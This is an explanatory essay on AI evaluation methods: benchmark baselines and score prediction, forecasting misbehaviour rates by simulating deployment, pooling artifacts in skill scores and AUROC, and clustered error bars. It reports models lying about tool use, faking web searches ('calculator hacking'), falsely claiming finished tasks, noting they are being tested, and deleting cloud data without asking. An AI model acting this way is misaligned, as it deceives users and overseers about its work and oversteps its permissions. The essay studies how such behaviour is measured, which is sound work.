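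The meaning of a human baseline depends on which people took the test and what the test left out. Recent Claude models have scored above the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, though Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. After using that model extensively in its own work, Anthropic still judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was or ignored important instructions.

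METR's results suggest why a model can pass the human baseline without being able to do the job. Mythos 5.1 was strongest on tasks with a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback. It performed below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR suspects that much real AI research has sparser and more expensive feedback than the tests do. If so, matching a person's score on the tests would not show that a model could replace that person.

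Anthropic has a more realistic test called CoBench. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past moment, and has to find the cause of a fault. The test includes only faults that Anthropic's engineers solved, so their score is in effect 100% and a model cannot show that it is better than they are. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

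When an evaluation measures what people achieve with an AI system's help, the baseline can be the same people working without it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes such results from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

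These figures are opinions about how work would have gone without the model. A second group working without it would provide a measured baseline, which would help because such opinions may be inaccurate. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all, the average answer was about four times. Anthropic put the effect on its overall progress at less than a factor of two, and METR suspects that the staff overestimated their own gains.

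### The other benchmarks

By the time an evaluator runs the twentieth benchmark on a model, the first 19 scores already give a good idea of the result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned this idea into a forecasting method. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the possible combinations. After converting the percentages and putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they predicted each missing score as

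overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The two u's describe the model and the two v's describe the benchmark. Using two pairs, each with one u and one v, gave the lowest error in predicting hidden scores. Most of the variation between models follows general capability. A second, smaller pattern separates performance on coding and long documents from performance on competition mathematics and web research.

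When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of a model's scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. That is good, given that just repeating a test can move a score by one to three points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the method ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

They also found five benchmarks from which they could reconstruct the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. This figure understates the error because they picked the five on the same data they used to measure it, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error.

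A test on 27 newly released models avoided the first problem, because the method was given only data from older models and a few randomly chosen scores for the new one. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten, but the calculation again counted the known scores as zero errors. If a model has 25 published scores and five are known, the median of the 25 errors is the 13th smallest, which is only the eighth smallest error among the 20 real predictions. With ten known scores, it is the third smallest of 15. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the added zeros, and the typical error on a score that nobody has measured is larger than these medians.

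Even so, the method gives evaluators a demanding baseline. If it predicts 60% and the model scores 62%, the new benchmark has added little to what people could already predict. A score of 75% would be more informative, because it might mean that the model has an unusual strength or that it saw the questions in training. Fable 5.1 gained 28 points over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench-Science but only about one point on SWE-bench Pro, and a reader who knew only the second result would probably not have guessed the first.

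Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not conclude that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary. A model's individual answers can show where it fails, which a predicted total cannot. Predicting a score is also a worse substitute for testing when the benchmark has little to do with general capability. In their data, one of the five benchmarks most weakly related to general capability was a safety benchmark.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

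Anthropic's headline table contains no predictions. The company's interpretation of the trend is closer to a forecast, because if Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from the new level. But Anthropic gave no margin or date. METR's judgement that Mythos 5.1 was "likely unable" to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks could also turn out to be wrong, though "likely" could mean 60% or 95%.

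Anthropic does name some thresholds in advance. It judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated two months later that research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, just short of a doubling, and possibly up to three times as fast. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

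Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's verdict on biological risk but objected that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it. For instance, the 15 working days were nearly double the earlier figure, but without a limit set beforehand, readers cannot tell whether 20 days would have led to a different decision.

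## Can a safety test's predictions be checked after release?

OpenAI estimated in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. It later graded a sample of the replies that ChatGPT users received from the model between 12 and 26 March, and found 63.4 violations per 100,000. The estimate could be checked this way because it was a number, unlike a verdict that some risk is "low".

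*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains the method behind such estimates and tests it on several models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did the work at OpenAI, so they could use its customers' private conversations.

### Replaying old conversations

In deployment simulation, researchers start with conversations that people had with the previous model. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that came after each one. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it using separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. If the grader finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real replies and compare the rate with the forecast. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that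 the grader makes equally often on simulated and real replies.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The user's later messages might also have been different with a new model, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The researchers also search the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. GPT-5.1 introduced one, "calculator hacking", in which the model does sums with its browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web. When the researchers later simulated that release, their search found the problem, so they could have known about it beforehand. This is one fairly common behaviour, and a simulation of this size would miss very rare ones.

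The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as fabricating facts or claiming to have finished a task.

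### What the researchers knew when they made the forecasts

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts came before the researchers had seen the results. For the earlier models, they ran the simulations in hindsight.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March. They describe this as before release, although the system card is dated 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the period they had chosen for measuring real traffic did not begin until 12 March.

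The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after that period had ended. The update changed the predicted rates but not the categories, the scoring rule or the statistical tests. They call the forecasts "outcome-blinded" because the outcomes already existed but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April. Readers have to trust that nobody looked earlier.

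After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines. Both corrections made the method look worse, and the researchers published the results from before and after them.

### Did it predict increases and decreases?

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content is a set of "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor did, one might expect more violations after release. The researchers compared this test with the simulation in nine categories across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases.

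In 13 of those cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

That gap overstates the difference between the two methods. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt. The test therefore predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only model with blinded forecasts, both methods got seven of nine directions right.

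The challenging prompts are also a weak baseline. The real rate rose in eight of the 13 cases, so predicting an increase every time would have been correct in one more case than the prompts were, though nobody could have known beforehand that "increase" was the better guess. OpenAI builds the test from difficult cases and warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The simulation was correct in 12 cases, four more than always predicting an increase.

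A forecast can get the direction of a change right and still be far off on the rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000. The simulated rate also rose, from 27.5 to 38.6, but 38.6 is little more than half the eventual rate.

### Did it predict the rates?

The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs, 20 for each of three models. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

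These figures need a baseline, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 and stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in about two. Anyone who knows roughly which problems are common will make predictions that correlate highly with the actual rates.

The obvious baseline is persistence, which here means using the previous model's rate as the prediction. The simulation was only slightly better than persistence on two measures calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4's 20 categories. Its correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for persistence, and its median error was a factor of 1.47, compared with 1.53.

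Here are six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (persistence) | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

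The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was within 5% of the actual rate, which had tripled. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation had predicted a steep fall, so its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change, was too low by a factor of about three.

For the formal comparison, the researchers had chosen a score based on logarithms. If p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate, the score for a category is

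−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

Lower is better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. They averaged the scores over the categories. They then calculated how often the simulation would show at least as large an advantage if, in each category, the difference were equally likely to favour either method. That share is the p-value. Williams and colleagues give the results for each version of the forecasts:

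| Version | Categories won against persistence | Categories won against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

After the corrections, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than persistence. The researchers had predicted that it would score better, and they report that the data do not support their prediction.

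The data don't show that persistence is the better method, either, because a few common misbehaviours dominate the average. In ten-thousandths of a point, the simulation scored 10.0 worse than persistence on fabricated facts, 5.7 worse on calculator hacking, and 9.7 better on lying about tools. Its total over all 20 categories was 6.5 worse. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have scored better than persistence.

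One of the two mistakes shows how fragile the result is. The researchers had mistyped the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made persistence look poor in that category and gave the simulation the better average overall, but persistence came out ahead once the number was corrected.

The challenging prompts gave worse forecasts partly because the researchers had to convert failure shares into rates for ordinary traffic. They did this by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, and with only three points, the fit could go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Because the researchers corrected this baseline after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

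Readers of the coverage might not learn that persistence did about as well as the simulation. The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, gives the 92% and the 54% but not the previous model's rate. The text of OpenAI's announcement mentions that rate as a baseline, but compares it with the simulation only for categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

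### Is it better when something changes?

Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation tied with persistence because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, which favors a forecast of no change. The simulation also has a fixed bias, which they think matters mostly where rates have changed little. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

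This pattern would appear even if the simulation had no special ability to detect change. The researchers picked the 11 categories because their rates turned out to have changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so persistence is wrong by at least that much in each of them and by less in the other nine. A forecaster who missed every rate by a factor of 1.45 would beat persistence in all 11 changed categories and lose in the other nine, despite being equally accurate in both groups.

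Before a release, the evaluator knows where the simulation predicts a change but not which rates will change, so a fairer test picks categories by predicted change. In the published, rounded rates, the simulation's predicted rate differs from the previous model's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The simulation was more accurate than persistence, which assumes the previous model's rate will continue, in four of them: lying about tools, needless requests for confirmation, help with violent wrongdoing, and stating that it was being tested. It was less accurate in the other four: harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking, and false claims of real-world experience.

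The simulation predicted better than the old rate in four of the eight categories. Eight categories are too few for a firm conclusion, but this result gives an evaluator little reason to trust a predicted change over the old rate. In three of the four categories where the simulation did worse, it predicted a substantial fall and the rate rose. In a safety test, such errors are worrying because they could reassure a company about a problem that is getting worse.

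The system card was all a reader had in March, and its forecasts were reassuring too. They implied that eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content would become less common. In the later measurements, eight of the 11 became more common, and the forecast direction was right for only four. This comparison is unfair to the method because the measurements changed in the meantime. The previous model's rate of hateful content, for example, was 27.1 per 100,000 in the card and 17.8 in the study.

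OpenAI concluded in the card that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in disallowed or misaligned behaviour. Hateful content then roughly doubled, and extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. The card gives no number for "very significant", so readers can't tell whether these increases contradict the conclusion.

### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from its predecessor's users and one from its own. This gives three rates for each category:

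- A: GPT-5.4 replaying its predecessor's conversations, which is the forecast
- B: GPT-5.4 replaying its own users' conversations
- C: GPT-5.4's real replies.

The gap between A and B comes from the change in conversations, since the model and the replay software are the same. The gap between B and C comes from the replay, since the conversations are from the same release. As ratios, they multiply to give the whole error:

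A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The two parts of the error can also cancel. If the change in conversations makes a forecast too high by a factor of two and the replay makes it too low by the same factor, the forecast will be right by luck.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error on calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

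This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay but cannot control what people will ask. They can also test the replay without waiting for another release, by simulating a model already in service and comparing the simulated replies with its real ones. However, the finding comes from successive models in one series. A new model with very different abilities might attract very different requests, making the old conversations a poorer guide.

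Rates also change while a single model is in service. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The study's sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. The researchers suggest that more recent conversations might have improved the simulation. Newer data might also have improved the persistence forecast, so a future comparison should give both methods the newest data.

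### Forecasts from public conversations

An outside evaluator can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. When the researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

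*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate as low as 1 or as high as 100. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but they can't detect that a problem has doubled.

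The forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the others. These six, which include lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background, mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so they give a model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

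Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader uses to judge deception. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception categories only modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. An OpenAI model judged the replies without a fixed list of misbehaviours. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement doesn't verify either test, because there were no rates of misbehaviour in real traffic from the other developers to compare with. To provide those rates, each developer would have to grade a sample of its own traffic, as OpenAI did, and publish the results.

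### Agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests to other systems. The files may have changed since the original conversation. If the researchers let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the damage they want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave that model access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and records of earlier tool use.

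The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what guessing would produce. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 in this way, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in its real sessions. They also forecast rates for its successor, GPT-5.5, but did not compare those with real sessions in the study.

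OpenAI has kept using the method, and for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be luck, and both models had the same tasks, so easier tasks can't explain Astra's lower count.

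The card presents this as an estimate of how the two models compare and gives no real rate for Astra. OpenAI could check Astra's simulated rate of 0.063% against its employees' later sessions with the model. The 53% reduction would be harder to check that way because employees may give a more capable model different work.

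## What goes wrong when unlike cases are pooled?

OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour looked accurate partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common. Meteorologists meet the same problem when they score forecasts for wet and dry places together. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) showed that pooling places with different base rates can give a high skill score to forecasts that have no skill at any of those places.

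### Two islands

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands, where the weather is so random that nobody can do better than forecast each island's climatology. Suppose the daily maximum temperature, in arbitrary units, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, but the mean is +1 on the warm island and −1 on the cold one. The forecaster predicts the probability that the maximum will be above zero. This happens on 84.13% of days on the warm island and 15.87% of days on the cold one, so the forecaster gives those two probabilities every day.

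On each island the forecasts have a Brier score of 0.8413 × 0.1587 = 0.1335. Climatology makes the same forecasts and gets the same score, so the skill is zero. But if someone combines the two records, the event occurs on half of all days. The baseline becomes a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and the skill becomes

1 − 0.1335/0.25 = 0.47.

All of this skill comes from knowing the islands' different base rates. Each base rate differs from the pooled rate of 0.5 by 0.3413, and 0.3413² = 0.1165 is the difference between 0.25 and 0.1335. In general, a forecaster who knows only the groups' base rates beats the pooled baseline by the variance of those rates. With means of +3 and −3, the reported skill would be over 0.99, but the forecaster still couldn't distinguish one day from another on the same island.

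Pooling also inflates a measure that AI researchers often use, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC). Choosing a threshold turns a probability forecast into a yes-or-no forecast, and lowering the threshold tends to raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0.5 for useless ones. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half.

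On each island, the forecast is the same every day, so every comparison is a tie and the area is 0.5. In the pooled record, any threshold between the two forecasts gives H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, and the area is (1 + 0.84 − 0.16)/2 = 0.84.

Hamill and Juras advise against calculating skill from pooled cases because it leads to false conclusions and hides real differences. If geography alone brings two models close to a perfect score, a good model and a mediocre one will look nearly alike. One could argue that the pooled score is still correct, but uses a different baseline, someone who doesn't know which island they are on. Hamill and Juras accept that skill can be calculated that way.

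### Wet places dominate the total

Hamill and Juras found inflated scores in real forecasts too. They scored 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the contiguous United States, on a grid of points about 32 km apart, on whether they correctly predicted more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours. With all the points in one contingency table, Gilbert's ratio of success was about 0.415. When they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the scores, weighted by group size, the ratio was about 0.28.

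The forecasts did best where heavy rain was common, and those places had too much influence on the pooled score. In an example from Hamill and Juras, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of heavy rain at two places, and neither gets any. The climatological chance is 5% at the dry place and 25% at the wet one. The forecaster's squared error is 0.0025 at both places, while climatology's is 0.0025 at the dry place and 0.0625 at the wet one. The skill is 0 at the dry place and 0.96 at the wet one, an average of 0.48. But adding up the errors before dividing gives 1 − 0.005/0.065 = 0.92. Both places have the right baseline this time, but the wet place still dominates the pooled score because climatology's error there is 25 times as large.

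The remedy is to score each group against its own base rate and then average the skill scores, weighting each group by its number of cases. This gives 0 for the two islands and 0.48 for the two places. The method works poorly when groups are small, because their skill scores are noisy and one very low score can pull the average down. It also needs a good estimate of each base rate, preferably from other years.

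Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. But this scores the forecasts on a different event, which may not matter to someone who needs to know about 5 mm of rain. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras recommend first testing it on climatological forecasts, which should score zero.

### Recognising the group instead of the case

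Pooling could make an AI monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor is meant to flag harmful replies, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000 replies to adversarial prompts and 1,000 to ordinary prompts. The monitor has learned only to recognise adversarial prompts, so it flags every reply in the adversarial set and none in the ordinary set.

| Test set | Harmful | Harmless | H | F | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
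| Adversarial | 600 | 400 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 990 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Pooled | 610 | 1,390 | 98% | 29% | 0.70 |

The monitor cannot distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and it misses every harmful reply to an ordinary prompt. The pooled figures might still lead a company to think it was useful.

Pooling also raised a neural network's score on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained the network on images from two hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on the NIH's. Ranking the pooled images by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

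The network could have learned to do much the same, since another network correctly identified the hospital from the images more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, results improved on pooled images from those two hospitals, but not on images from a third.

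Researchers who predict whether AI agents will fail face the same difficulty. Detecting a failing run early could save a lot of computing, and published predictors often report an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictors with one that uses no information from the run itself, only how often the same agent failed on its other attempts at the task. This predictor reached 0.945 on about 80,000 coding runs. Among attempts at a single task, it cannot distinguish one run from another, so its AUROC is 0.5.

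The reason is that AUROC compares pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. Let w be the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts by the same agent at the same task. Then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC for same-task pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC for all other pairs).

With hundreds or thousands of tasks, very few pairs of runs come from the same task. In these data their share, w, was below 0.0007, so a monitor's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task hardly affected its pooled score. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run scored 0.686 on the pooled runs and 0.543 within tasks.

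The pooled score can still be useful, because knowing which tasks usually fail helps people decide where to use computing. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs on a fixed budget, allocating computing this way solved more tasks than stopping unpromising runs. Stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. The figure of 0.945 also depends on having earlier attempts at the same task. A predictor given only the task's description and the name of the code repository reached about 0.6.

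Questions differ in difficulty as much as coding tasks do. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) examines 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 and reports an AUROC of 0.873 for a predictor that uses only the results of other attempts at the same problem. For most problems, there was only one other attempt. Tools that read a model's internal state have published scores between 0.79 and 0.95, so much of their apparent skill could come from recognising hard problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure of a model's certainty ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 80% of the time when the two answered different questions, but only 58% of the time when they answered the same question.

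### Scoring each group separately

Some AI researchers now calculate scores within groups. *ReasonOps* (2026) computes the AUC separately for each problem and then averages the results. On this measure, models that checked their own reasoning scored 0.512, barely better than chance. A predictor that saw only the type and position of each reasoning step scored about 0.70, so it had some skill even after the effect of problem difficulty was removed.

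Scoring unlike cases separately can change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) tested ways to estimate whether a model's answer is right, using four sets of questions about sound and images. When the questions were pooled, an existing method scored 0.637 and one of the paper's own methods scored 0.612. When each set was scored separately and the four scores were averaged, the existing method scored 0.602 and the paper's method scored 0.610. The second gap may be due to chance, but the existing method no longer had a clear lead.

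Pooling can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of chemistry questions and 50% of law questions. It would appear perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, but a lawyer who relied on the 70% would get wrong answers half the time instead of the expected 30%.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.806, without any information about the individual task. Treating all tasks as equally difficult still gave 0.715, because the data also mixed strong and weak agents. The paper's remedy, much like the local median, was to predict how hard each task is relative to the others in its benchmark.

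*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) calculates the errors of AI weather models separately by country, region, national income, and land or water. Every model tested had errors that were uneven across each of these divisions, which a global average would hide. But these are raw errors, and temperature varies much more in some places than in others. A larger error in Canada than in Indonesia might only mean that Canada's weather is harder to predict. Scoring each country against its own climatology would help to distinguish a weak model from difficult weather.

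### How many separate cases are there?

A large pooled sample can also contain much less information than its size suggests. Neighbouring grid points share much of their weather, so their errors tend to be similar. If cases come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose a weather service checks 120 sites each day and r is 0.3. The factor is 36.7, so one day's 120 forecasts are worth about 120/36.7 = 3.3 independent ones. The service gains much more from adding days than from adding sites, which barely helps because one day's forecasts can never be worth more than 1/r independent ones.

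Test questions for AI systems also often come in groups. One example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is DROP, a reading test with more than 9,500 questions on fewer than 600 passages. A model that misinterprets a passage may get several questions wrong.

A model scores 70% on a test with ten questions on each of 100 passages. If the 1,000 questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 points, and the 95% range would be about ±2.8 points. If answers to questions on the same passage have a correlation of r = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, and the range widens to ±5.5 points.

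Evaluators don't have to guess r, because they can calculate the effect from the scores. If sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average and n is the number of questions, Miller's formula is

clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, most of these products are positive and the error bar widens. Results from Anthropic's models show how much this can vary:

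| Test | What the questions in a group share | Naive SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP's questions gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would have. RACE-H has far fewer questions per passage, which is probably one reason its error bar hardly changed.

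Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. When two models answer the same questions, both tend to fail the hard ones, so their scores are correlated. If each model's scores have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the difference between their scores on a question has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), the same expression as for the error of a persistence forecast. With ρ = 0.5, this variance is half what it would be if the models had answered unrelated questions.

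For more complicated results, evaluators can use a bootstrap, which means redrawing the data at random many times to see how much the result changes. METR (2026) does this for a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. It redraws families first, then tasks, then attempts, and gives tasks in large families less weight.

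The resulting ranges are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for a later model, Opus 4.6, fell from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which the model had done unusually well.

The right error bar also depends on the claim. The US standards agency NIST, in *New Report* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark's own questions comes from how a model's answers vary across repeated attempts. A claim about the wider population must also allow for chance in which questions the benchmark included. A benchmark can therefore show a clear difference between two models on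 its own questions without showing one on similar questions.

A shared grader is another source of dependence, because its mistakes affect the scores of many answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring variation between AI graders and between the prompts they receive made standard errors 53% to 70% too small. Adding more questions makes the problem worse, since the error bar shrinks while the grader's bias stays the same.

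Many evaluators still publish no error bars. In July 2026, Chandrahas's paper *evalci* described the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model without testing whether a gap between models could be luck. The free program evalci can account for related questions by resampling them in groups, but it needs the result for each question. Chandrahas had only total scores for a public comparison of nine models, and so treated all 14,042 questions as independent. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question might have made some of those gaps clearer, while accounting for related questions might have cast doubt on others.

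## Which scores reward honest forecasts?

Large samples and careful grouping are of limited use if forecasters can score better by issuing forecasts that differ from their real judgement. Meteorologists call this hedging, a word that means almost the opposite in everyday speech. As Wilson and Ebert explain in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, people usually accuse forecasters of hedging when they avoid a definite answer, for instance by giving rain a 60% chance. A meteorologist would call that forecast honest if the forecaster really believes 60%, and would call it hedging to announce 100% because it scores better.

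In *Playing the score* (2007), Jolliffe quotes two statements that Murphy and Epstein published in 1967. The first was that a meteorologist's probabilities should express true beliefs, and the second was that a meteorologist judged by a particular score "can, and should, be expected to 'hedge'". Both are plausible, and they conflict only if hedging can improve the score.

### Absolute error and squared error

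Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. The score is the absolute error, the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0. A forecast of p has an expected error of

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

The expected error falls as p rises. It is 0.42 for the honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

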